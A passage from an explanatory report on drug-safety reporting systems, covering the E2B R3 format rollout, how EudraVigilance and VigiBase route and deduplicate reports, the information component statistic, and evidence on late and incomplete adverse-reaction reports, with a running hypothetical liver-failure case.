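Its replacement, R3, took much longer. By May 2005 ICH had released a draft revision for consultation. The next year it decided to develop the message format with ISO, HL7 and other standards bodies, to create a common framework that could also serve medical devices, veterinary drugs and cosmetics. Two test versions, a second public consultation and ISO ballots followed. ISO published its standard in November 2011, and ICH reached agreement on R3 in San Diego on 14 November 2012, seven and a half years after the first draft. The agreement recommended R3 to the regulators of the EU, Japan and the United States, but each still had to decide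 when to require it.

In the EU that took almost ten more years. The safety committee recommended mandatory use in October 2019, and EMA's management board agreed in December. According to EMA's *Mandatory use of international standard for the reporting of side effects*, the agency set the date as 30 June 2022, giving companies two and a half years' notice.

FDA began accepting R3 reports about marketed medicines on 16 January 2024. For the eighteen months before that, a company that reported from its own database had to write the same case in R3 for EudraVigilance and in R2 for FDA.

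FDA originally planned a transition of about two years. On 6 April 2026 it added six months, making R3 compulsory from 1 October 2026 for reports sent through the gateway. Clinical trial reports had already switched to R3 on 1 April. *FDA sets October deadline for new safety reporting format* (Eglovitch, 2026) described the notice as the latest in a series of steps that had begun with voluntary use. Companies that type their cases into the web form didn't have to do anything, but those that use the gateway weren't allowed to use the form, even if their new software wasn't ready.

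FDA appears to have kept the October deadline. In late November, its page for companies still gave 1 October as the start date, and the agency had announced no further extension. The page has no figures on how many companies missed the date or how many reports the gateway rejected in the first weeks, so it is too early to say whether the change went smoothly.

The United States made R3 compulsory almost fourteen years after the San Diego meeting. Technical difficulty explains part of the delay, since every company and authority had to change its database, software and staff habits. Incentives probably explain more. A company gains little by switching while its regulator still accepts the old format, and a regulator that switches early imposes costs on companies that must keep the old format for other regulators. The waiting ends only when there is a fixed deadline, and both EMA and FDA set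 theirs years after the standard was finished.

### Regional fields and the older format in VigiBase

Even a compulsory common format varies between regions. ICH designed R3 with so many fields that, in its view, requests for extra local data "should not be necessary". But the XML structure lets regions add their own fields and terms outside the harmonised set, as the training organisation ECA points out in *FDA´s Implementation Guide for ICH E2B (R3)*. FDA has added US data elements to ICH's, and a separate guide explains them. Regions also set their own rules on attachment types and file sizes.

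Some local fields are hard to avoid because regulators work under different laws. But a company that sells in several regions has to maintain each region's version, and nobody can compare countries on a field that only one of them collects. Versions can also differ because one region has yet to adopt a change that both agreed to. EudraVigilance, for example, still lacks the new codes for support programmes.

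VigiBase has been even slower to move to R3. In October 2026, Barrett and colleagues at UMC described it as storing reports to the R2 specification. Choo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Identification of Factors That Influence the Quality of Adverse Event Reports*, explain that it accepts R2, R3 and an even older WHO format called INTDIS, and converts them all into a form that closely resembles R2. So when a company marks each reaction as serious or not, VigiBase may have no field for that information.

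Putting up with this lets countries with old software keep sending reports, and UMC can pool the data without waiting for the slowest member to upgrade. A body that collected AI incidents could likewise accept simple reports at first and convert them later, though it would lose some detail.

Malaysia's reports give a rough idea of how much a format might affect the detail in a report. Choo and colleagues examined 132,738 Malaysian reports from 2005 to 2019 and found that 67% of those in E2B format were well documented, compared with 17% of those in the older INTDIS format. The format can't explain the whole difference, because the E2B reports were mostly newer and Malaysia improved its training and reporting tools over the same years. The documentation score is also built from E2B fields, which may put INTDIS reports at a disadvantage.

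## From national centres to VigiBase

In most countries, the national centre reviews case reports and then sends them to UMC in Sweden. *Adverse Event Reporting with Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Older Patients*, a study of cancer drugs that used VigiBase data, describes this process. In the EU, companies report to EudraVigilance instead of a national centre, and EMA sends the cases to UMC.

### The Portuguese case on the EU route

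The company that makes the gout tablet sends its report to EudraVigilance, EMA's system, by 18 March. The system sends one copy to Portugal's medicines authority, which needs to know about harm in the country's hospitals, and another directly to UMC, so the Portuguese centre doesn't have to forward the case. If the pharmacist had phoned the Portuguese centre instead of the company, the centre would have entered the case in EudraVigilance, and UMC would have received it from there.

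In 2025, EMA rerouted 287,551 company reports to national authorities and forwarded 658,743 reports to WHO's database. The number of patients is smaller. For example, the 641,898 reports that EudraVigilance received that year from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) concerned 463,567 patients, because many cases had at least one follow-up report.

EMA is required to forward reports only of reactions that happened in the EU. Almost two-thirds of the reports that EudraVigilance received in 2025 came from outside the European Economic Area, because companies must also report serious foreign cases. If EMA forwarded those as well, UMC would get an American patient's case from both the United States and EMA. The limit avoids such duplicates, but UMC then depends on every other country to send its own cases.

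### A country that uses UMC's software

Many countries have no equivalent of EudraVigilance, and building one would be expensive. UMC offers programme members VigiFlow, a system that national centres can use to collect, store and structure their reports. A companion app, VigiMobile, lets people report from a phone.

Uganda is one of the countries adopting these tools. According to WHO's *What is Pharmacovigilance?*, WHO and UMC trained more than 50 Ugandan vaccine safety staff in Entebbe in May 2025, including people from the regulator, the immunisation programme and the regional referral hospitals. Suppose a nurse at one of those hospitals sees a child have a seizure a few hours after a vaccination. She enters the case on her phone, and the regulator and the immunisation programme can both read it immediately. The regulator's staff check the report and send it to UMC from the same system.

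The Portuguese report passes through a company's database, a gateway and EudraVigilance before it reaches UMC, while the Ugandan report stays in UMC's software throughout and needs no conversion. WHO expects the tools to speed up both reporting inside the country and submissions to the global database. WHO and UMC introduced VigiMobile in Eritrea at a workshop in October 2025, and the app is meant to replace paper forms there.

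This arrangement is attractive for any new reporting scheme because a country with a small budget can start collecting reports without first writing software, and its reports arrive in a usable format. But the country also comes to depend on one foreign organisation for a basic public service.

### What the law requires and what membership asks

Article 28c of Regulation 726/2004, the law that governs EMA, requires the agency to make reports of all suspected adverse reactions in the EU "promptly available" to WHO, according to EMA's *Transfer of data on suspected adverse reactions to WHO*. EMA has run the transfer since 2017.

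Elsewhere, the duty to report usually comes from membership of the WHO programme. Uppsala Monitoring Centre lists regular reporting among members' obligations, but it also says countries "are asked" to send reports at least every quarter, and preferably more often. Reports must be in an E2B-compatible format. Unlike a drug regulator, WHO cannot punish a national centre that sends no reports.

A quarterly schedule can delay a report by about three months. If a centre sends its cases on 31 March and a company's report arrives on 1 April, UMC may not see that report until the end of June. The company may already have used the 15 days it is allowed, so the case could be three and a half months old by then even though everyone had kept to the rules.

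### What happens to personal data

Companies and national authorities mask some personal details before a report enters EudraVigilance. In 2025 EMA published guidance on which data elements they must mask or leave out, following an audit by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog. The guidance also considers which details are necessary for monitoring safety.

Further conditions apply to the copies sent to Sweden. EMA and UMC set these out in an exchange of letters, which they updated in 2020 to fit EU privacy law. They kept the conditions after reviews that began in 2022 and 2024, and a 2025 revision of EMA's policy on access to EudraVigilance did not change them.

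VigiBase no longer holds patients' initials, according to Barrett and colleagues, the UMC researchers who tested the new duplicate-finding software. This protects privacy but makes duplicates harder to find, because initials used to help UMC recognise two reports about the same person. An analyst who opens the Portuguese case in VigiBase can still see the woman's age and sex, the country, the reporter's profession, the dates, the outcome and the suspected role of each drug. The national centre often has much more information.

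### Coding and searching at UMC

When the Portuguese report arrives, UMC stores it and its follow-up as one case, with the MedDRA code for acute liver failure and the WHODrug code for the tablet's active substance.

*Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases* lists the five levels of MedDRA. Coders choose terms from the lowest level, but analysts usually count at the next level up, the preferred term, which groups synonyms and spelling variants. Analysts can also use ready-made searches, in narrow and broad versions, that collect related terms from across the dictionary. A broad search for liver damage would find both "liver failure" and "acute liver failure", but it would also include patients with milder problems, so someone would have to read more irrelevant cases.

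### Finding two reports about one patient

If the Portuguese pharmacist reports to both the company and the national centre, VigiBase receives two reports about the same woman, and nothing in their case numbers links them.

The 44 million reports form almost a thousand trillion possible pairs. UMC's computers can compare about a billion pairs a second, so checking every pair would take about eleven days. To save time, the software compares two reports only if they share at least one drug and at least one affected organ system.

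UMC has used a program called vigiMatch to find duplicate reports for over a decade. It adds points when two reports agree, deducts points when they disagree, and flags the pair if the total passes a threshold. A match on something rare adds more points, because two reports that both mention the gout tablet are more likely to concern one patient than two that both mention paracetamol, which millions of people take. If either report omits the patient's age, age doesn't affect the total.

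The older version measured rarity by worldwide figures, so it could treat two unrelated patients as suspiciously alike in countries with unusual patterns of medicine use. For example, a malaria drug may be rare in VigiBase as a whole but routine in one African country. The software also gave too many false alarms for vaccines, because a campaign may give thousands of children of the same age the same injection in the same week, and many will have a fever. UMC stopped using it on vaccine reports.

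Barrett and colleagues built a new version that judges rarity within the patient's own country. It also extracts dates from the written narrative and gives partial credit for dates a few days apart. If the company's report says the woman's skin turned yellow on 20 February and the pharmacist's form says 22 February, the near match still counts as evidence that the reports are duplicates. The researchers trained separate models for drugs and vaccines, using pairs of reports that UMC staff had labelled by hand and millions of random pairs that were almost certainly not duplicates.

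The researchers used a January 2023 copy of VigiBase and excluded reports on COVID-19 vaccines, leaving about 27 million drug reports and 1.8 million vaccine reports. To measure false alarms, they ran each model on billions of random pairs of reports until it had flagged 100 as duplicates, which a doctor then judged. To measure missed duplicates, they used pairs that UMC had labelled and pairs that authorities in the United States, Spain, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had confirmed.

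| | Old version, drugs | New version, drugs | New version, vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged pairs that were real duplicates | 41% | 54% | 92% |
| Known duplicates found, by test set | 24–53% | 40–86% | 80–85% |

The improvement was largest where the old version did worst. For one African country, the old version would have removed 5,679 of 19,042 reports as duplicates, almost 30%. The doctor checked 15 of the flagged pairs and found no real duplicates. The new version would have removed 286 reports, and 6 of the 15 pairs checked were real duplicates. For a second African country, the number of real duplicates among the 15 pairs checked rose from 0 with the old version to 13 with the new one. For a European country, the two versions performed about equally, with 8 real duplicates out of 15 for the old version and 6 for the new.

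Samples of 15 are small, but the first country's result is hard to explain by chance. Software tuned to worldwide averages could have removed much of the evidence from a country that submits few reports.

The new version is still far from reliable for drugs. Nearly half the pairs of drug reports it flags are not duplicates, and on the hardest test set it misses 60% of known duplicates. Missing details explain some of these errors. Even a person reading the VigiBase copies could not have recognised certain duplicates that a national authority had confirmed, because the details that proved the match had stayed in the national database. A national centre that checked for duplicates before sending its reports would have more information to compare.

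Nobody knows exactly how many duplicates VigiBase contains. *Evaluation of cardiovascular toxicity of the atezolizumab and bevacizumab combination*, another study of cancer drugs, used data from December 2022 and left out the 667,322 reports (2% of the total) that UMC suspected of being duplicates. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) used data from the end of 2025 and a different matching method, and removing duplicates reduced its dataset from 42.4 million reports to 39.5 million, or by nearly 7%.

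### Observed and expected reports

A drug with many reports will have some about almost every common complaint, so a raw count is little evidence that the drug and the reaction are linked. UMC compares the number of reports that mention both with the number it would expect if the two were unrelated. The expected number is the number of reports for the drug multiplied by the number for the reaction, divided by the total number of reports in the database.

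Suppose VigiBase holds 40 million reports, of which 10,000 mention the gout tablet and 20,000 mention acute liver failure. One report in 2,000 concerns acute liver failure, so the tablet's 10,000 reports should include about 5 such cases. In fact there are 25, including the Portuguese woman's. UMC's measure of this excess is the information component (IC):

IC = log₂((observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5))

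Here it is log₂(25.5 / 5.5), or about 2.2. A value of 0 means that the pair appears as often as expected, and each additional point means that the ratio doubles.

Adding 0.5 to both numbers pulls the score towards zero when there are few reports. For example, if a rare drug and a rare reaction have an expected count of 0.01, a single report is 100 times the expected number. That report would score 6.6 without the adjustment and scores 1.6 with it.

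A value of 1.6 still gives too much weight to one report, so UMC also calculates a range of plausible values, called a 95% credibility interval, and looks at its lower end. If the lower end is above 0, the excess is unlikely to be a fluke of small numbers. The lower end for the gout tablet is about 1.6, or roughly three times the expected rate. The pair with a single report attracts no attention because its lower end is about −2.2.

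Duplicates can badly distort the result when counts are small. Six reports against an expected 0.5 give a lower end of about 1.3, which looks like a clear excess. If those six reports are three copies each of two patients' cases, the lower end falls to about −1.3 and the apparent signal disappears.

Many reports about one product can also hide a problem with another. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that 13.9% of all reports in VigiBase involve a COVID-19 vaccine. To take a hypothetical example, if 2% of 34 million older reports mentioned fever, a drug with 10,000 reports would be expected to have 200 fever cases, and 400 would be twice the expected number. Adding 6 million vaccine reports, 30% of which mention fever, would raise fever's share of the database to 6.2% and the expected number for the drug to 620. The same 400 cases would then look unusually few. Analysts can avoid this by leaving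 out the vaccine reports, as Panajotovikj and Mestres did in their own calculations, but they first have to notice that those reports have changed the expected numbers.

The IC measures how often people report a drug and a reaction together, not how often the drug causes the reaction. VigiBase doesn't record how many people took the gout tablet without an adverse reaction. An IC of 2.2 could reflect a dangerous drug, a newspaper story that prompted patients to report, or doctors tending to prescribe the tablet to people whose livers were already failing.

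### Reading the cases and warning the national centres

An assessor reads the 25 cases to find out which explanation fits, checking whether the liver failed after the patient started the tablets, whether it recovered when the doctor stopped them, and whether tests ruled out hepatitis. If 15 of the patients had also taken an overdose of paracetamol, a well-known cause of liver failure, the IC would still be 2.2 but the evidence against the gout tablet would be much weaker. The narrative field and follow-ups like the one the Portuguese company sent in April matter most at this stage. If the VigiBase copy of a report leaves out something important, only the national centre or the company can supply it.

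If the suspicion remains after review, UMC tells the national centres. Members may also share signals they have found themselves and decisions such as a change to a drug's label.

National centres can search VigiBase with VigiLyze, UMC's search and analysis tool, without waiting for UMC to notice a problem. Portuguese or Ugandan staff can look up the gout tablet and see cases from every member country. EMA and the EU's member states also consult VigiBase when they investigate a risk. If a regulator has three domestic cases of liver failure, seeing 22 more from elsewhere could determine whether it opens an investigation.

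The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) has about 200 staff. At a 2026 event, it described itself as an independent, self-funded, non-profit foundation that operates the programme under an agreement between the Swedish government and WHO.

### The size of VigiBase and where its reports come from

VigiBase held over 40 million reports at the end of 2024, about 80% on medicines and 20% on vaccines, according to *VigiBase* (2026), a profile of the database. Panajotovikj and Mestres counted 42.4 million a year later, and Barrett and colleagues give 44 million for January 2026. Those two counts were taken only weeks apart, so the difference between them probably reflects different ways of counting as well as growth. About 40% of all reports have arrived since 2021 and 70% since 2016.

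Member countries contribute very unevenly. Panajotovikj and Mestres give these shares by WHO region, leaving out reports on COVID-19 vaccines.

| WHO region | Share of VigiBase reports |
|---|---|
| Americas | 43.7% |
| Europe | 26.7% |
| Western Pacific | 21.1% |
| South-East Asia | 4.1% |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 2.9% |
| Africa | 1.6% |

WHO's African region has roughly one in seven of the world's people, so its share of reports is about a ninth of its share of the population. A reaction that mainly affects Africans, perhaps because of a local disease or a medicine that richer countries rarely use, is therefore much less likely to stand out. Joining the programme gives a country access to other countries' reports, but does not by itself get the country's own clinics to submit them.

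VigiBase also overlaps heavily with FAERS, the older US database. After removing duplicates within each database, Panajotovikj and Mestres found about 11.1 million reports that appear in both, which is 55% of FAERS and 28% of VigiBase. An analyst who finds a signal in FAERS and then looks for confirmation in VigiBase might be counting many of the same patients twice.

The other 9.1 million FAERS reports had no match in VigiBase. Some are probably foreign cases that the United States did not pass on, but only about a fifth of FAERS reports come from outside the Americas, so this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The matching method must also have missed some copies. It compared contents such as drug, reaction, age and dates, and small differences in two fields could make it miss a match. It found no match in the other three databases examined for 92% of the reports in Japan's public database,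 even though Japan belongs to the WHO programme. The real overlap may therefore be larger than the study suggests.

### Whether American reports still arrive

The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that the US health and state departments announced that the withdrawal was complete. In May, the country was absent from the World Health Assembly for the first time, according to *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*, a Health Policy Watch article republished by the public health network EMPHNET.

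It is unclear whether American case reports still reach VigiBase. Neither UMC nor FDA appears to have announced that the reports have stopped or that they will continue. The data in the 2026 profiles end before the withdrawal, so they can't show whether reporting continued after it.

Leaving WHO need not end the exchange. The programme's members include regions and territories as well as countries, so a participant doesn't have to be a full member state of WHO. UMC is also a separate foundation, so FDA could send it files without dealing with WHO's headquarters. But UMC runs the programme on WHO's behalf, and a national centre is supposed to be its country's contact with WHO on drug safety. A government that wants no dealings with WHO could easily object to both arrangements.

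The loss would be large. The 11.1 million reports that appear in both VigiBase and FAERS give a rough idea of how much VigiBase depends on the United States. Old reports would stay, but new American cases would no longer add to the counts, which would matter most for drugs that go on sale in the United States first.

UMC could recover part of the loss from other sources. FDA publishes data from its reports, which is how Panajotovikj and Mestres obtained FAERS, but the public files omit the narratives that an assessor needs. EudraVigilance also holds many serious American cases. EMA's legal duty to share with WHO does not cover those cases, so sending them would require a new arrangement.

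The US withdrawal from WHO changes little for companies within the United States, because federal law still requires them to report to FDA. PharmTech's *US Withdrawal From WHO Creates New Pharma Logistics Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Henrik Johanning, an executive at the consultancy Epista Life Sciences, who expects most companies to keep following FDA, EMA and ICH rules. He worries that weaker American involvement will let those rules diverge in the longer term.

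Argentina has also told WHO that it is withdrawing. In May 2026 the Assembly noted this and decided to take no further action. The EU's reports are better protected from this kind of political break, because EMA would have to keep sending them until legislators changed the regulation. For an international scheme in another field, a legal duty to pass on reports would be harder to negotiate than voluntary membership, but it would keep reports coming for longer after a political dispute.

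### What the 2026 resolution asks of states

The same Assembly adopted resolution WHA79.11 on pharmacovigilance. Health Policy Watch describes it as an update to the framework of 1963.

According to WHO's *79th World Health Assembly adopts resolution to strengthen pharmacovigilance* (2026), the resolution asks member states to strengthen their systems for monitoring medicines, vaccines and other health technologies, join those systems together, improve their regulators' capacity and train more staff. It also encourages them to use digital tools and "real world data", meaning information from ordinary care, such as hospital records and insurance claims. Such data could provide a count of the people who took a medicine and stayed well, which VigiBase lacks.

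WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*, a daily summary of the Assembly, adds that states committed to building patient reporting into their national systems and working more closely with one another. They also endorsed setting priorities by risk, so that a country with few assessors can concentrate on the products most likely to cause harm. The resolution responds partly to COVID-19, when regulators had to find and handle safety signals quickly while false claims about vaccines spread.

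WHO's tasks are to write guidance, develop technical tools and help countries train staff. It will report to the Assembly on progress between 2028 and 2032. WHO's summaries of the resolution include no deadline for sending reports to VigiBase and no penalty for countries that send none, so compliance with the request for quarterly reports still appears to be voluntary.

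## How late and how incomplete the reports are

Most reports from companies reach EudraVigilance on time by EMA's measure. The charts in EMA's annual report on the database appear to give the on-time rates for 2025.

| Sender | Serious cases within 15 days | Non-serious cases within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 96.9% | 80.4% |
| National authorities | 86.0% | 70.7% |

The year's totals imply that companies sent between 1.1 and 1.3 million reports on serious cases, so at a failure rate of 3.1%, roughly 34,000 to 41,000 were late. The 15-day and 90-day limits also apply to national authorities, according to EMA's *Automated Compliance Monitoring based on reporting timelines* (2025). Companies and authorities both missed the 90-day deadline more often than the 15-day one, probably because staff deal with serious cases first.

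EMA counts the days from the date of the most recent information, which the sender enters in the report, to the date the report reaches EudraVigilance. This can hide a long delay. Suppose the company in the Portuguese case forgets the pharmacist's first call and misses the 18 March deadline. The pharmacist calls back with the test results on 25 March, and the company sends its first report on 9 April, giving 25 March as the date of the latest information. The report is 22 days overdue, but EMA counts it as on time. The report also includes the date the company first received information about the case, so EMA could count from that date, but it doesn't do so in its published rates.

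The rates also leave out the time before the company heard of a case, and cases the company never sent. They combine first reports with follow-ups, so a prompt follow-up counts as much as a prompt first report. EMA began sending monthly compliance notices on 3 September 2025, but these reached all senders only in December, too late to have much effect on the year's figures.

### Late reports to FDA

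The main evidence for the United States is *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events* (2015), a research letter by Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic in JAMA Internal Medicine. It covers companies' first reports of serious and unexpected events that FDA received between January 2004 and June 2014. The sample contained 1,613,079 reports, according to Healio (2015). FDA received 9.94% of them after the 15-day limit. Of those 160,383 late reports, 40,464 concerned patients who had died, according to *Some adverse drug events not reported by manufacturers to FDA* (Medical Xpress, 2015).

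Companies sent about 88% of reports of deaths on time, compared with 90% of other reports, according to MDedge's *Drug manufacturers delayed reporting serious unexpected adverse events*. Reports of deaths were still more likely to be late after the researchers adjusted for the patient's age, sex and weight, other medicines, who had reported the event, and whether the report was on paper. The researchers suggest that companies may take longer to verify a death, but the rules don't allow extra time for that.

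The true figure is probably above 10%. FDA has accused some companies of classifying serious events as less serious, which removes those cases from the 15-day group. *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events*, in The Pharmaceutical Journal, reports that the researchers also raise this point.

The American study covers an earlier decade and counts only first reports of unexpected reactions, while EMA's figures include follow-ups and reactions already on the label. The two sets of figures therefore don't show that European reporting is three times as punctual.

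Rita Redberg, the journal's editor, complained that companies had faced no disciplinary action for late reports. She and the researchers favoured direct reporting to the FDA by doctors and patients. This would remove the company's delay, but doctors would still need time to suspect that a drug caused the harm.

### Cases that never left the company

FDA inspectors visited Novo Nordisk's US company in January and February 2025. The resulting warning letter, FDA's *Novo Nordisk Inc* (2026), describes how the company mishandled individual reports. On 9 December 2024 a consumer taking semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, told the company about suicidal thoughts. The case entered the queue for medical review on 16 December. Under the company's procedure, reviewers should have finished most serious cases by day 10, but nobody reviewed this one until 3 February, after the inspectors had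 noticed it. FDA received it two days later, 58 days after the consumer's report and 43 days late.

The inspectors also found cases that the company had not sent to FDA. A consumer had a disabling stroke while taking another of the company's drugs, liraglutide, and the company rejected the case because the consumer did not blame the drug. A man taking semaglutide died, and the company declared the report invalid for lack of a patient identifier, although the inspectors found one in the original record. A doctor told a company representative that a depressed patient on semaglutide had died by suicide. The company recorded no attempt to learn more, and it still had not sent that case when FDA issued the letter in March 2026.

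The stroke case arose partly from a difference between countries' reporting rules. Novo Nordisk's internal analysis concluded that its rule for rejecting such cases was consistent with foreign regulations but not with American ones, which require a company to report an event whether or not anyone considers it drug-related. The company discovered the problem in April 2024 and closed its investigation that December without removing the faulty definition from its procedure.

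The letter describes selected cases at one company and gives no error rate. Novo Nordisk told FDA that by 6 February 2025 it had submitted all the urgent cases from that investigation. It also said it would move safety calls from contractors to its own health professionals. FDA found the company's replies too vague to judge.

### From the first symptom to the database

Researchers measure the whole delay by comparing the date a reaction began with the date a database received the report. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hashiguchi, Imai and colleagues, 2015) did this for six drugs, using FDA data from 2002 to 2009. Three of the reactions were on the drug's label when it went on sale, and FDA issued public warnings about the other three later.

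| Drug and reaction | On the label at launch | Median days from onset to FDA, before any later warning | Median days after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aripiprazole, neuroleptic malignant syndrome | Yes | 99 | – |
| Rosuvastatin, muscle breakdown | Yes | 113 | – |
| Teriparatide, high blood calcium | Yes | 125.5 | – |
| Varenicline, suicidal behaviour | No | 173 | 57 |
| Exenatide, pancreatitis | No | 238 | 87 |
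| Telithromycin, severe liver injury | No | 327.5 | 16 |

The delay was longest for reactions that weren't listed on the drug's label. A doctor whose patient has liver failure after taking the antibiotic telithromycin may not suspect the drug if its label doesn't mention the liver. A public warning gives doctors a reason to suspect it, and reports then arrive much faster, but the warning comes only after someone has recognised the danger.

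The study is small, with only 28 reports of severe liver injury with telithromycin, and the researchers chose the six drugs arbitrarily from cases that had attracted wide media coverage. The exact medians may therefore not apply to other drugs. But the delay fell sharply for all three drugs after FDA's warnings, which is unlikely to be chance.

If companies mostly kept to the law, they could have caused only a small part of these delays. The full 15 days the law allows would be less than 5% of telithromycin's 327.5-day delay. About nine in ten urgent reports reached FDA on time in roughly the same years, so most of the delay probably came before any company knew of the case. Hashiguchi and colleagues estimate that if the slow reports had arrived 15 days after the reaction began, the telithromycin reports would have formed a statistical signal 7 to 14 months sooner.

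Reports can take even longer to reach VigiBase. *An analysis of the trends, characteristics, scope, and performance* (Masuka and Khoza, 2020) covers 4,071 reports that Zimbabwe sent between 1993 and 2017. The median time from the reaction to the report's entry in VigiBase was 548 days, about a year and a half. The middle half of the reports took between 266 and 1,131 days, so a quarter took more than three years.

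Vaccine reports were the slowest, averaging 1,181 days. Reports from a programme that trained clinic staff to look for reactions to HIV and tuberculosis drugs averaged 811 days, and ordinary spontaneous reports averaged 683. Zimbabwe's regulator checks each report and assesses the likely cause before uploading it. Masuka and Khoza say from experience that data entry depended on having enough staff, so many of the reports may have been waiting for someone to type them in.

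These figures combine the nurse's delay with the regulator's. They are also slightly too high for some reports, because the researchers used the first of the month when they didn't know the exact day the reaction began. Comparable figures covering many countries are hard to find, so it is unclear how typical Zimbabwe is. *Inconsistent Country-Wide Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions to Antimicrobials in Sierra Leone* also found delays among 566 reports from 2017 to 2021, and recommended compulsory reporting and performance targets.

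### Which delays the law controls

The studies measure different stretches of the route, but together they suggest where the time goes.

| Stage | Legal limit | Evidence of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Patient or clinician: from the reaction to the first report | None for patients; each EU state decides whether clinicians must report, and in the US reporting is voluntary | Probably most of the 99 to 328 days in the six-drug study |
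| Company: from day 0 to the regulator | 15 days for urgent cases | About 3% late in the EU in 2025; about 10% late in the US from 2004 to 2014 |
| National centre: checking and entering reports | 15 or 90 days in the EU; national rules elsewhere | 14% of serious cases late in the EU; a likely staffing backlog in Zimbabwe |
| Transmission to VigiBase | "Promptly" in the EU; elsewhere a request to send reports at least quarterly | No separate measurement |

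The strictest deadline therefore applies to a stage that is usually short. If the Portuguese pharmacist had phoned 300 days, rather than 11, after the woman's first symptom, the only legal deadline would still have been the company's 15 days. Legislators can more easily set a deadline for a company that has already received a report than for a doctor who has not yet recognised a reaction.

There may also be a delay after a report arrives. EMA and the national authorities screen EudraVigilance with statistical tables that EMA produces every one, three or six months, depending on the substance. In 2025 it produced 14,555 tables for 2,799 substances. The breakdown implies that about a quarter of the substances had monthly tables, nearly half had quarterly ones, and the rest had one every six months. An assessor may read an alarming case sooner, but a pattern visible only in the statistics could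 go unnoticed for months.

### How many reactions nobody reports

Most drug reactions are never reported. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a systematic review of 37 studies from 12 countries, in which the median under-reporting rate was 94%, or six reports for every 100 patients with a reaction. Severe reactions also go unreported. For toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die and peel away, under-reporting may reach 96%.

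The 94% is a median from studies in different places, so it isn't a reliable figure for any particular drug. A more recent study of antidepressants, *Temporal Patterns of Adverse Events Associated With Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors*, gives a common estimate that reporting systems capture about 1% to 10% of true events. For the same number of reports, the estimated number of true events is ten times higher at 1% than at 10%.

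The share of reactions that doctors report changes with publicity, with how serious a reaction seems and with how well reporters know the system. These changes can distort the ratio of observed to expected reports. If doctors reported the same small share of every reaction to every drug, the ratio would stay about the same, and analysts would mainly have to wait longer for enough cases. An unfamiliar reaction in a country with little reporting may produce no cases to compare.

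The number of reports a country produces can depend heavily on the effort put into collecting them. Malawi produced 22 reports between 2000 and 2016, according to *Challenges and lessons learned from four years of planning and implementing pharmacovigilance*. The drug company GSK and its partners then supported training and mentoring for health workers, and 228 reports arrived in 18 months. After 30 months the total was 511. Even after the training, Malawi was far below WHO's benchmark for an established system of 200 reports per million people a year, which would be about 3,600 reports annually for its roughly 18 million people.

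### Missing details

UMC scores how complete each VigiBase report is. A report starts with a score of 1, which the software multiplies by a penalty for each important item that is missing. *Vigi4Eudra-score* (Christ, Dubrall and colleagues, 2026) sets out the penalties.

| Missing item | Deduction |
|---|---|
| Time between starting the drug and the reaction | 50% |
| Reason for treatment, outcome, sex or age | 30% each |
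| Dose, country, reporter's profession, type of report or free text | 10% each |

A report that a woman felt dizzy after taking a named tablet might omit her age, the dose, the dates, the outcome and the reason for treatment. Its completeness score would be 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.15. A report missing only the time to onset scores 0.5, above the VigiBase average of about 0.44. UMC considers a report well documented if it scores around 0.8 or higher.

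South African reports are about as complete as the global average. Matlala, Lubbe and Steyn (2023), in *The completeness of adverse drug reaction reports in South Africa*, examined 8,438 reports from 2017 and found a mean completeness score of 0.456, with only 11.3% well documented. Christ and colleagues adapted the score to EudraVigilance and tested it on about 15,000 reports in four sets, including one on severe allergic reactions and two on children. The mean scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.59. Their version may score reports slightly too low because it treats a date without a day as missing, while UMC's original gives partial credit.

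Some countries do much better. Malaysia's average completeness score over five years was 0.79, according to Choo and colleagues, and Zimbabwe's was 0.81. Zimbabwe's reports were unusually detailed but extremely late. Most came from the programme for HIV and tuberculosis clinics, whose reports were more complete than spontaneous ones. Good forms and training can evidently make reports more complete without making them arrive sooner.

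In Malaysia, newer reports from drug companies were less likely than others to be well documented, and those from pharmacists were more likely. Among older reports, the strongest predictor of good documentation was the number of staff at the national centre. These are associations, but a centre with more staff is plausibly better able to ring hospitals for missing dates.

Like the gateway's checks, the score doesn't test whether the information is correct. A low score also doesn't always mean that the information is absent, since the missing date may be in the narrative, which the software doesn't search.

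Missing dates are a particular problem because an assessor needs them to check that the reaction followed the drug. *A real-world pharmacovigilance study of romidepsin* found usable onset information in only 276 reports, or 21.48% of cases, in FDA's data on that cancer drug. For entrectinib, another cancer drug, *Safety profile of entrectinib in NSCLC* found valid onset times in 203 of 520 reports. Masuka and Khoza had to exclude reports without an onset date from their calculation of reporting delays, so the delay for those reports is unknown.

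### Why counts don't give rates

The number of reports about a reaction depends on three quantities:

reports = people taking the drug × risk of the reaction × share of reactions reported

A database gives only the number of reports. Suppose VigiBase holds 25 reports of liver failure with the gout tablet. If one million people took it and 1% of cases were reported, there were 2,500 cases and the risk was one in 400. If ten million people took it and 10% of cases were reported, there were 250 cases and the risk was one in 40,000. A regulator might withdraw the tablet in the first situation and only add a warning in the second, but VigiBase would hold the same 25 reports in both.

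Even a good count of a drug's users, from sales figures or insurance records, doesn't show what share of reactions is reported. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, serious reactions reported to FDA rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, and reported serious events grew four times faster than outpatient prescriptions. Prescription numbers can't show whether medicines became more dangerous or people reported more of the harm they saw.

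Reports from European patients and consumers in EudraVigilance fell 11%, from 127,329 in 2024 to 113,300 in 2025. A drop like this could mean fewer reactions, less interest in reporting, or both.

### What automation can speed up

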